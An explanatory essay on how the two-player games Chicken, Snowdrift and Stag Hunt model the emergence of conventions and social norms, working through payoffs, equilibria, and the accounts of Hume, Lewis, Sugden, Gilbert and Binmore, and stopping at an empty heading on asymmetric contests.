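# Chicken, Snowdrift and Stag Hunt as models of how conventions and social norms arise

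## The games, and what counts as a convention or a norm

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Chicken, Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt are among its smallest models, with two players who each have two choices. Philosophers, economists, biologists and legal scholars use them to explain how people come to share rules that nobody set, such as which driver waits at a narrow bridge or who owns a piece of land.

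Chicken takes its name from a contest between teenagers who drive their cars at each other. Whoever swerves first loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove. In Snowdrift, a drift blocks the road between two drivers, and each would rather the other shovelled it. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

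### Reading a payoff table

A payoff table lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. The legal scholar Richard McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives these numbers for Chicken:

| | Driver B yields | Driver B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A yields** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Driver A holds out** | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

Driver A picks a row and Driver B picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. A's payoff is listed first, so if A holds out and B yields, A gets 4 and B gets 0. The numbers measure how much each player values the outcome overall, including pride.

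The game is symmetric, meaning the two drivers could swap places without changing the table, so four payoffs are enough to describe it. T is the payoff for not yielding to someone who yields, R the payoff when both yield, S the payoff for yielding alone, and P the payoff when neither yields. (The letters come from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for temptation, reward, sucker's payoff and punishment.) Here T = 4, R = 2, S = 0 and P = −1. Any symmetric game with the ordering T > R > S > P is a game of Chicken, whatever situation it describes.

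A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If the other driver yields, holding out earns 4 and yielding earns 2, so the best response is to hold out. If the other driver holds out, yielding earns 0 and holding out earns −1, so the best response is to yield. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

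Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. They are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver yields. Neither driver gains by switching, since the one who yields would drop from 0 to −1 by holding out, and the other would drop from 4 to 2 by yielding. The remaining outcomes are not equilibria because either driver could gain by switching, from 2 to 4 if both yield and from −1 to 0 if both hold out.

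Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Let p be the probability that the other driver yields. Yielding earns 2p on average, and holding out earns 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. A driver has no reason to randomise unless the two choices earn the same, so 2p = 5p − 1, which gives p = 1/3. When each driver yields with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 on average.

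This is a poor result for both players. Each holds out two thirds of the time, so they crash in 4/9 of their meetings. If a rule settled who yields, and each player was favoured half the time, they would average (4 + 0)/2 = 2 per meeting. That is 4/3 more than strangers average when they have to guess.

With letters in place of numbers, the same steps give p = (S − P) / [(S − P) + (T − R)]. If the crash cost each driver 10 instead of 1, p would rise to 10/12, or 5/6, and each driver would average 5/3. Oddly, the worse crash would leave both better off, because in equilibrium they would yield much more often. The algebra shows only that drivers who adjusted this way would have no reason to stop, so experiments are needed to find out whether real people do adjust.

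### Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt

In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) build the Snowdrift payoffs from a benefit b, which both drivers get once the road is clear, and a cost c, the labour of clearing it. A driver who shovels alone bears all of c, and two who shovel together bear half each. With b = 4 and c = 2, a driver who stays in the car while the other shovels gets T = 4, and the one who shovels gets S = 4 − 2 = 2. If both shovel, each gets R = 4 − 1 = 3, and if neither does, each gets P = 0.

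The payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, with shovelling as the yielding choice, and the pure equilibria are again the two outcomes in which exactly one driver shovels. If the other driver shovels with probability p, shovelling earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 and staying in the car earns 4p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, the mixed equilibrium, where each driver earns 8/3. Doebeli and Hauert give the general result as 1 − c/(2b − c), which is also 2/3 here. They read it as a share of a population, so two thirds of the drivers might always shovel and the rest never, instead of every driver shovelling two thirds of the time. They count the game as a social dilemma because the average of 8/3 is below the 3 that everyone would get if all shovelled.

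Chicken and Snowdrift have the same payoff ordering, and a rule for who gives way helps in both. With these numbers, though, the gain is four times as large in Chicken. If two drivers in Snowdrift settled who shovels and took the better side equally often, each would average (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is 1/3 more than by guessing. In Chicken the corresponding gain was 4/3.

McAdams's numbers for the Stag Hunt are R = 4 for hunting stag together, S = 0 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, so that T = P = 3:

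| | Hunter B: stag | Hunter B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter A: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter A: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The general payoff ordering is R > T ≥ P > S. The best response to stag is stag and the best response to hare is hare, so both matching cells are pure equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is risky. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, while hunting hare always yields 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only when p is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk dominant.

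At p = 3/4 the two choices earn the same, so there is a mixed equilibrium here too, but it is a tipping point. Each hunter does better with the stag if p is slightly higher and with the hare if it is slightly lower. In Chicken, by contrast, the more often others yield, the better it is to hold out.

The tipping point depends on the payoffs an author picks. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), a study of repeated games, gives a stag hunter 10 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, and gives a hare hunter 8, which puts the threshold at 4/5. McAdams's everyday example is a bank run. Depositors are content to leave their money in as long as others do, but want it out if enough others are withdrawing, so the same bank with the same depositors can be stable for decades or empty in a day.

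### One swap from the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known two-by-two game, has a different structure. A prosecutor can convict two prisoners of a minor offence but needs a confession to convict them of a serious one. In McAdams's telling, a prisoner who alone confesses goes free and the other gets five years. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both confess, they serve three. Confessing is better when the other is silent (no years instead of one) and also when the other confesses (three years instead of five). It is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other does. This is true for both prisoners, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. Silence, or cooperation, corresponds to yielding, and the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S.

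Swapping two payoffs that are adjacent in rank turns one of these games into another. Chicken has T = 4, R = 2, S = 0, P = −1. Exchanging the last two, so that P = 0 and S = −1, gives a Prisoner's Dilemma, because yielding to someone who holds out is now worse than holding out too. The website EvoLudo describes this exchange of S and P as the only formal difference between Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Exchanging the top two as well, so that R = 4 and T = 2, gives a Stag Hunt, because cooperating is now the best response to cooperation.

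| Game | Ordering | T | R | S | P | Pure equilibria | Yielding or cooperating in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | One yields, one does not | 1/3 |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | One shovels, one does not | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | Both stag, or both hare | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Both defect | None |

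Small changes in circumstances can turn one game into another. Suppose the snow freezes, so that clearing it costs 6 while getting home is still worth 4. Shovelling alone now yields −2, which is worse than the 0 from staying put, and shared shovelling yields 1. Doebeli and Hauert note that Snowdrift becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the cost is between one and two times the benefit. McAdams turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt by supposing that the prosecutor has too little evidence for any conviction without a confession. Both prisoners then go free if neither confesses, so each wants to stay silent as long as the other does.

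It is safer to identify a game by the order of its payoffs than by its name. *Convention* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a table headed Hawk-Dove in which two fighters get 1/2 each and a player who gives way to a fighter gets 0. Fighting is therefore the better reply to a fighter, and the game shown is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two fighters must each get less than a player who gives way to a fighter.

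McAdams also argues that, because the games are so close, anyone who thinks Prisoner's Dilemmas pervade social life should expect Chicken and the Stag Hunt to be common too. The argument is suggestive but weak as evidence of frequency. Payoff orderings that differ by one swap may still differ greatly in the money or injury at stake, and one has to look at actual disputes and joint projects to find out how often each game occurs.

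### Matching, and doing the opposite

The set also includes two simpler games, pure coordination and Battle of the Sexes. In pure coordination, the players want to make the same choice and do not care which one it is, as when drivers choose which side of the road to drive on. In Battle of the Sexes, the players also want to make the same choice, but they disagree about which is best. For example, two friends would each rather eat together than apart, but one prefers Luigi's restaurant and the other Fabio's. Firms whose products have to work together face this problem with technical standards, since each firm would like the common standard to be its own.

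Chicken differs from both, because the players solve it by doing different things. McAdams, like many authors, still calls it a coordination game because both players want to avoid the crash and there is more than one way to avoid it. Others use the term only for games in which players try to match each other's actions, and call Chicken an anti-coordination game.

When everyone drives on the right, each driver also wants every other driver to keep right. But if the rule in Chicken is that whoever arrives second must yield, the second player obeys because holding out would bring −1 instead of 0, yet would prefer that the first player break the rule and yield too, which would bring the second player 2. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hawk-Dove has no coordination equilibrium, which the philosopher David Lewis's definition of convention requires.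 People can therefore follow a rule for Chicken while some of them resent it, which is hard to imagine with the rule of the road.

### Convention, social norm, spontaneous order

A convention is a regularity in behavior that people follow because they expect others to follow it, and a different regularity could have held instead. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention because drivers keep right expecting others to do the same, and keeping left would have worked equally well if everyone did it. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, because people don't do them because others do.

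A social norm is a shared rule that people feel they ought to follow, and breaking it brings disapproval or punishment. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) describe norms as rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and add that they can work without being written down. Housemates who take turns cleaning a shared bathroom, for example, have a norm. Each would be better off skipping a turn while the others carried on, but the thought of what the others would say helps to restrain them. *Social Norms* (2011) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that following a convention is in a person's immediate interest once others follow it, while following a norm almost never is.

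A norm can change the game that people are playing, an idea central to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms. Suppose the housemates sharing a bathroom start in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the table, where T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. If disapproval lowers the payoff by 3 for anyone who shirks while the other cleans, T falls from 4 to 1 and cleaning becomes the best response to cleaning. The housemates are now in a Stag Hunt, where they still need some assurance that the others will do their part.

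Spontaneous order is a social pattern that results from many people's actions but that nobody designed. Ordinary language is the standard example. Bertrand Russell found it absurd to imagine elders who could not yet speak holding a meeting to agree on the word for a cow. Money can begin in the same way, as when prisoners of war came to use cigarettes as currency.

These terms can overlap because they describe different aspects of a pattern of behaviour. "Convention" refers to what keeps the pattern going, "norm" to how people judge those who break it, and "spontaneous order" to how it began. A government that announces which side of the road people will drive on creates a convention by design. A footpath worn across a park lawn is spontaneous but need not be a norm or even a convention, since each walker may be taking the shortest way. Rules for Chicken often fit all three terms. Queueing,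 for example, is in the interest of the person at the back because the others would resist a push to the front. People also scold those who push in, and most queues form without an organiser.

A rule's usefulness does not show that people adopted it for that reason, or that anyone adopted it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norms raises this objection to explanations that start from a norm's function, and adds that many norms persist despite being harmful or inefficient, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities. The games can accommodate such cases. In Stag Hunt, two hunters who each expect the other to go for hare will both go for hare, and neither can do better by switching alone.

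### Where history and culture come in

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the payoffs determine what rational players do. Culture can still matter by changing the payoffs, for instance by making betrayal shameful, but as McAdams points out, it has no further influence once the payoffs include that effect. Two communities with the same payoffs should therefore behave the same way.

That inference fails for a game with several equilibria. Two valleys could have identical single-lane bridges and identical drivers, all facing the Chicken payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1, and still follow different rules. In one valley the car that arrives first crosses first, while in the other the car coming downhill does. Drivers in both valleys are making best responses, so nobody could work out from the payoffs alone which valley has which rule. They would also need to know what drivers there expect, which depends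 on what happened before. McAdams gives the example of a group in which the youngest member has always borne some burden. Everyone will expect the youngest to bear it again, and that expectation is enough to make it happen.

Only a minority of the possible two-by-two games leave this kind of room. A player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways if there are no ties, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 tables for two players, or 144 if the order of rows and columns is ignored. According to *TMGBench* (2024), a collection of such games for testing language models, 108 of the 144 have exactly one pure equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. These figures count logically possible games and don't measure how often people meet each one.

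A model with two equilibria is harder to test than a model with one, because it is compatible with either outcome instead of making a definite prediction. Someone who explains the rule in each valley by "history" after the fact has not yet explained much. A better explanation would show how expectations form and why they settle on one rule and not another.

The Prisoner's Dilemma also has this problem when the same people play it repeatedly. Cooperation can then become an equilibrium, because each player can punish a betrayal by refusing to cooperate later, but the players have to agree on what counts as cooperation. McAdams describes two neighbouring farmers who share a fence, one of whom thinks it needs repair every year and the other every three months. Each may do what seems to be a fair share and still look like a cheat to the other. If each then retaliates, the cooperation ends even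 though both wanted it.

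## Equilibrium theory: how several stable outcomes yield one convention

Hume explained how people settle on a shared rule long before game theory existed. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he argued that possessions cause conflict because they are scarce and one person can take them from another undamaged. The remedy is a convention of leaving each other's goods alone. Each person sees that following it is in their own interest as long as their neighbours do the same. The convention cannot have begun with a promise, since promising is itself a convention. The rule gains force slowly, as people experience the trouble that comes from breaking it and grow more confident that others will keep to it.

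Hume compared this to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised anything. Later writers disagree about which game the rowers are playing. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* treat it as a Stag Hunt, in which rowing together is best for both, sitting still is second best and rowing alone is worst. The philosopher David Lewis treated it as pure coordination, with the rowers matching each other's rhythm. A quarrel over a single field looks more like Chicken, because each claimant would most like the other to give way. Unlike later definitions of convention, Hume's account of mutual expectation does not depend on which game is being played.

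A general agreement to respect possession still leaves open who possesses what. Hume rejected giving each thing to the person it suits most, because several people may be equally suited and all of them judge their own case with partiality. People rely instead on plainer facts, such as who holds the thing now or who occupied it first. These facts have the advantage of being visible to both claimants, though Hume conceded that they depend largely on chance and often leave goods in the wrong hands.

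### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling took up the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. In another test, people had to pick a meeting place on a map, and seven out of eight chose the bridge, according to Colwell. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. It doesn't have to be the best outcome, or even a good one, as long as it stands out and each person expects the other to notice that it does.

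Schelling meant the idea to cover conflict as well. In a preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy who had thought that conflict and common interest could coexist but were essentially separable. They are not separable in Chicken, because both drivers want to avoid a crash but disagree about who should swerve.

Focal points seem to have less influence in such disagreements. The American Economic Association summarised an experiment in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to claim disks of different values. Many pairs ended up in a game of Chicken, with both players claiming the most valuable disk until one gave up just before the buzzer. In one layout, the player on the left earned 10% more on average over 72 matches, although their only advantage was psychological. So a focal point can favour one side in a conflict, but people don't simply accept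 it as they accept Grand Central Station.

### Lewis's conditions

In *Convention*, Lewis (1969) combined Hume's account of mutual expectations with Schelling's coordination games to explain how language could be conventional without an original agreement. He argued that agreement is only one source of matching expectations, and that precedent is another.

Lewis gave an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people rang back, each would find the line busy, and if both waited, the call would not resume. Residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back. The convention could as easily have been that the other person, or the older of the two, rang back. Once residents had followed the rule successfully a few times, they had reason to expect others to follow it again, and therefore reason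 to follow it themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on convention lists Lewis's final conditions for a convention, which he defines as a kind of regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The table applies these conditions to driving on the right and to a rule for Chicken under which whoever arrives first goes and the other yields.

| Condition | Driving on the right | First to arrive goes, in Chicken |
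|---|---|---|
| Everyone conforms | Met, with rare exceptions | Can be met |
| Everyone expects everyone else to conform | Met | Can be met |
| Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes | Met, since nobody wants a collision and few care which side they use | Not met, since the outcome that gives one driver 4 gives the other 0 |
| Everyone wants everyone to conform, provided that all but one do | Met | Not met, since the driver who yields would like the other to yield too |
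| Everyone would want the same for some alternative regularity | Met by driving on the left | Not met, since the opposite rule is also stable but has the same flaw |
| All of this is common knowledge | Disputed | Disputed |

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis later relaxed his definition of convention to allow occasional exceptions, so driving on one side of the road is still a convention even if a drunk driver fails to follow it.

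In Lewis's view, driving laws do not make the rule any less of a convention. The highway patrol gives drivers an extra reason to keep right, but if everyone else drove on the left, almost anyone would join them and risk the fine. Similarly, the economist Robert Sugden noted in *Spontaneous Order* (1989) that British drivers often break the laws on seat belts and windscreen wipers, but even those who drive drunk usually keep left.

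To see exactly where Chicken fails, suppose that one driver always follows the first-to-arrive rule and that each driver arrives first half the time. With the payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1, the averages are:

| What the other driver does | Rule-follower's average | Other driver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the same rule | 2 | 2 |
| Always yields | 3 | 1 |
| Always holds out | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Follows the opposite rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |

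If one driver follows the rule, the other does best by following it too, so the rule is an equilibrium. But a driver who follows the rule would rather meet someone who always yields, and so does not want everyone to conform. If the drivers could choose only between the two opposite rules, each would get 2 if their choices matched and 1/2 if they didn't, so their interests would coincide, as they do when drivers choose which side of the road to use.

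A rule can meet Lewis's definition of a convention even if its payoffs are unequal. In one version of the telephone problem, the person who rings back pays for the call and gets 1, while the one who waits gets 2. The caller would rather be the one waiting, but does not want the other person to ring too, because both would then get 0. In Chicken, by contrast, the driver who has to yield gains if the other breaks the rule and yields too, which violates Lewis's condition.

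The Stag Hunt raises a different difficulty, which is whether hunting hares can be a convention. Hunters who always stay with the stag are following a convention, and Lewis argued that those who always hunt hares are too, because none of them would gain by hunting a stag alone. The philosopher Seumas Miller disagreed. With the payoffs used here, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does and so has no preference about whether the other conforms. Hare hunting therefore fails Lewis's final definition of a convention, which requires people to want others to conform, although it meets his first, which requires only that nobody would be better off if one person acted differently.

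Lewis also recognised that people may be unable to reach an equilibrium that all of them prefer. He imagined a millionaire who offers to share a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends in $10, but who keeps the money if even one does not. Each man would have to be almost certain that the other 999 would contribute, so the millionaire can expect to keep the money. The stag hunters need much less confidence, but each must still believe that the chance of a partner staying is above 3/4.

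### The traffic light

Even if Chicken has no convention in Lewis's sense, it still has stable rules, and some theorists have changed the definition to include them. They use correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, each player sees a signal before choosing, and no player can gain by ignoring the signal while the others follow theirs. In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so their choices are not correlated.

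Suppose a traffic light at the narrow bridge shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each is equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green knows the other will stop, so going earns 4 and stopping would earn 2. A driver who sees red knows the other will go, so stopping earns 0 and going would earn −1. Neither gains by disobeying, even without police or cameras. They never crash, and each averages 2, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium in which they randomize independently.

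In some games of Chicken, a private signal does better than taking turns. With payoffs T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0, a fair light averages 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 from independent mixing, because two yielding drivers do nearly as well as a driver who goes alone. Suppose instead that a referee draws one of three equally likely cards, which assign "go" to the first driver only, to the second driver only, or to neither, and privately tells each driver whether to go or yield. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by going instead of 6. A driver told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to go or to yield, so yielding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5, more than from the light or from mixing. The instructions must be private because a driver who knew that both had been told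 to yield would go.

The signal can be an ordinary fact, such as who arrived first, who is coming downhill or who already holds the land, as long as both players can see it and link it to the same choices. Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, defined a convention as a correlated equilibrium in which every participant also wants their intended action to be common knowledge. This definition includes rules that are not Nash equilibria of the original game. The common-knowledge requirement fits Chicken poorly, however. A driver who means to yield gets 2 instead of 0 if the other driver is unsure and yields too, so the first driver may not want the intention known. In later work Vanderschraaf, like Sugden, dropped the requirement that a convention solve a coordination problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this amounts to deleting Lewis's condition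 that everyone should want everyone else to conform.

The economist Herbert Gintis compares a social norm to a choreographer who gives dancers matching parts. *Evolutionary stable correlation as a core problem of social ontology* (2025) recounts an example by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, in which two tribes graze cattle on either side of a dry river bed. Anyone could cross it, but both tribes know where it is, and herders who expect to be attacked on the far side do best to stay on their own side. Hindriks and Guala think that some animals also coordinate this way. In their view, these animals can respond only to a fixed set of signals, such as which butterfly reached a patch of sunlight first, while people can invent new ones.

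The correlated equilibrium definition of convention suits Chicken better than Lewis's does, because it explains why people follow a rule that some of them would like others to break. But it is also more permissive, since any visible event could serve as the signal and the theory does not identify which one people will use.

### How a convention becomes a norm

So far, people follow the rule only because it benefits them. Hume thought that property began this way and that moral approval came later. In a small group, everyone can see that theft threatens the peace, but in a nation the connection is harder to see, and people are tempted to make exceptions for themselves. They still notice when others wrong them, and through sympathy they also disapprove of wrongs done to strangers. Eventually they apply the same standard to themselves. Parents and politicians encourage this moral feeling, and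 concern for reputation strengthens it, though Hume denied that politicians could have created it from nothing.

Lewis argued that someone who breaks a convention acts against their own preferences as well as everyone else's, so others have grounds for reproach. The argument works for driving on the right but less well for Chicken, where others sometimes welcome a breach.

Sugden's version, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), covers Chicken because it depends on whom a breach harms. People who follow an established rule expect others to follow it too, and they resent anyone whose breach leaves them worse off. Most people dislike being resented, which gives them a further reason to conform. At the bridge, a driver who arrives first and goes expects 4, but gets −1 if the other driver refuses to yield, and will resent it. If the first driver yields instead, the second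 gets 2 rather than 0 and has no reason for resentment. Resentment therefore protects whoever the rule favours, and it can do so even when the rule is unfair, for instance when the same people always have to yield.

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished types of norm by the problem each solves. Coordination norms, such as the rule of the road, help people choose among equilibria. Prisoner's Dilemma norms use sanctions to stop people from defecting. Norms of partiality protect an unequal arrangement, such as one in which some people own property and others have none. Rules for Chicken partly resemble norms of partiality, because one side gets 4 and the other 0. The person who gets 0 cannot gain by holding out once, but might accept −1 a few times to teach others to back down. A norm that condemns holding out makes the unequal outcome more secure.

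Cristina Bicchieri holds that norms matter most where self-interest and common interest conflict. In her view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms, people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. When enough people have these expectations, a mixed-motive game becomes a coordination game. In the first section's example, the housemates' disapproval turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt in this way.

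The same penalty has a different effect on Chicken. If disapproval lowered the payoff for holding out against a yielding driver by 3, T would fall from 4 to 1. Yielding would then be better whatever the other driver did, earning 2 instead of 1 against a driver who yields and 0 instead of −1 against one who holds out. Mutual yielding would be the only equilibrium. A norm of general courtesy would therefore remove the problem of who yields, whereas a norm that the second to arrive must yield would reinforce one solution to it.

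These writers disagree about whether obligation is part of a convention or something that may be added to it. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher and one of Lewis's main critics, holds that it is part of the convention. She argues that rational people could meet all of Lewis's conditions without thinking that anyone ought to conform or reproaching those who do not. Showing that conventions tend to become norms does not answer this objection, because some might not. In her own account, a convention exists when people jointly accept a rule, and they then owe it to each other to follow it. Similarly, two people travelling together owe it to each other not to wander off, unlike strangers who happen to share a seat on a train.

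Gilbert also objects that Lewis requires too much conformity. A social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few people still send them. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik of Uganda, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports the wider point that a norm can exist without much visible compliance. Starving hunters went out alone to avoid situations in which they would have to share their catch, which would have been pointless if they had not felt bound by a norm of sharing.

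Gilbert's theory fits friends and clubs better than the bridge. Two drivers who have never met have hardly accepted anything jointly, yet each may be furious with the other for pushing in. Sugden's argument explains this anger without assuming that they form a group. Gilbert has since conceded that Lewis's analysis may describe some social phenomena well while hers describes others. That seems right, so finding a stable regularity does not by itself show that the people who follow it feel obliged to.

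### Does a convention need common knowledge?

The game theorist Ken Binmore accepts Hume's and Schelling's accounts of convention but rejects Lewis's requirement that conventions be common knowledge. In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, Binmore (2008) argues that an event becomes common knowledge only if it follows from a public event, one that cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has. Two people may gain common knowledge through eye contact, but a whole country never does, so driving on the right and valuing gold would not be conventions under Lewis's definition.

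Computer scientists illustrate the difficulty with two generals on opposite hills, who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. One sends a messenger to propose an attack. The messenger might not get through, so the other general sends back a confirmation, which might also get lost and so also needs confirming. However many messages arrive, the plan never becomes common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) turned the story into a game in which computers confirm every message automatically. He proved that if the players stick to their usual action when no message is sent, they must also stick to it after any number of confirmations.

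But people who arrange by text to meet for coffee usually manage it with a proposal and an "OK". Binmore traced Rubinstein's result to the automatic replies. When he and Larry Samuelson let the players decide whether to confirm, they found equilibria in which the players coordinate after any chosen number of messages. In one, a proposal and a single reply are enough, while others require a long exchange of confirmations, which Binmore compares to dinner guests who take a long time to leave.

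An experiment by Binmore and colleagues suggests that groups can also reach a convention without any such exchange. Subjects each demanded part of a sum of money and received it only if their demands were compatible. They first played ten rounds against robots that steered each group towards a particular division, then thirty rounds against one another. The groups ended up at different equilibria, and their members tended to call their own group's division the fair one.

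Defenders of Lewis reply that he meant something less demanding. Robin Cubitt and Sugden argue that by common knowledge he meant something different from what game theorists later formalised, and that his version concerns what people have reason to infer from shared evidence. Lewis himself thought that people rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth order, where a second-order expectation is what I expect you to expect. An American who has seen thousands of cars on the right can infer that an oncoming driver has seen much the same. Binmore answers that cultural transmission of this kind still does not produce common knowledge in the formal sense.

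For Chicken, the formal requirement is stronger than necessary, because the drivers need only beliefs about what the other will do, however they formed them. A driver who arrives first should go if the chance that the other will yield is above 1/3, and one who arrives second should yield if that chance is below 1/3.

### Why follow precedent?

It is harder to explain where those beliefs come from. Lewis answered that whichever rule worked last time stands out, but Gilbert objects that standing out is not a reason to act. Each of us should follow precedent if the other will, but rationality alone doesn't guarantee that either of us will. The philosopher Brian Skyrms similarly asks how it could become common knowledge that everyone will choose the salient option, which on this view Lewis assumed without explaining.

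Lewis anticipated part of the objection. He suggested that people may tend to repeat what worked, or may only suspect one another of doing so, and that either is enough to settle the choice when they have no stronger reason to do anything else. This claim is psychological, and in making it he conceded that rationality alone does not select the convention. The attempt to do without psychology has worked poorly. Under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how perfectly rational players choose among equilibria, two friends who are indifferent between two restaurants should pick at random, so they miss each other half the time.

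Experience can supply the missing reason if people treat the past as a guide. In the model called fictitious play, each player assumes that others will choose each action as often as they have so far, and picks the best response. A hunter whose partners have stayed for the stag in nine hunts out of ten will stay, since 0.9 is above the threshold of 3/4. Once the players reach an equilibrium in which each would lose by switching alone, they remain there. The model's weakness is that each player ignores that the others are learning too.

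Learning also requires people to see the same pattern. Suppose you rang me yesterday, the line went dead and you rang back. Today I ring you and the line goes dead again. Lewis noted that we could follow yesterday's precedent either by having you ring back again or by having the original caller ring back, who today is me. More cases usually resolve the ambiguity, but only for people who find the same similarities natural. Skyrms argues that evolutionary models don't need salience, because chance differences in how people start out are enough to determine which convention wins. Sugden replies that models of learning implicitly assume that everyone already classifies situations in the same way.

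## Evolutionary models of Chicken: how an arbitrary difference settles who yields

Skyrms's claim that chance differences can determine which convention arises comes from evolutionary game theory. In these models, each player has a habit, such as always yielding, and doesn't reason about what others expect. Habits with higher payoffs become more common, either because animals that have them leave more offspring or because people copy whoever is doing well.

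The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the field's central idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy, in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot spread once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(A, B) for what strategy A earns on average against strategy B. Then A is stable if, for every alternative B, either

- E(A, A) > E(B, A), or
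- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

While strategy B is rare, its users meet users of A nearly every time, so B dies out if it does worse than A in those meetings. If the two do equally well against A, B dies out if it does worse than A in the few meetings with users of B. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field's first fifty years, calls the evolutionarily stable strategy an elaboration of the Nash equilibrium, since a stable strategy must be a best response to itself and also pass this tie-break.

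### When nobody can tell the players apart

Suppose that drivers at the narrow bridge cannot see who arrived first. Let x be the share of a large population that yields. With the payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1, yielding earns 2x on average and holding out earns 5x − 1. Under the replicator equation, a habit spreads at a rate equal to its present share multiplied by the gap between its own payoff and the population's average. That average is x(2x) + (1 − x)(5x − 1), so yielding beats it by (1 − x)(1 − 3x), and

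dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

If half the drivers yield, those who yield earn 1 and the others earn 1.5, so yielding becomes rarer. If a fifth yield, those who yield earn 0.4 and the others earn nothing, so yielding becomes more common. Under the replicator equation, the population moves from any mixed starting point to the mixed equilibrium, where one third of drivers yield.

A driver who yields at random one third of the time also passes the stability test. Everyone earns 2/3 against such a driver, so the first condition is a tie. Against people who yield with some other probability q, the random yielder earns 3(1/3 − q)² more than those people earn against each other, which is always positive. The habit is stable even though drivers who share it crash in 4/9 of their meetings, because a habit spreads by earning more than the average, whether or not it raises that average.

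*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the general version. Two animals contest a prize worth V, and an animal injured in a fight loses D. If both fight, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so the average payoff is (V − D)/2. When D is larger than V, the stable share of fighters is V/D. The payoffs used here correspond to V = 4 and D = 6, so two thirds fight.

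The result depends on how habits spread. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, players compare themselves with the person they have just met. A driver who yields to one who holds out gets 0, sees the other get 4, and switches to holding out. Yielding eventually disappears, and everyone holds out and gets −1. Replicator dynamics better suit people who judge a habit by its results across many encounters. Both models assume random meetings, whereas agents in some simulations choose their partners.

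### When players can see who arrived first

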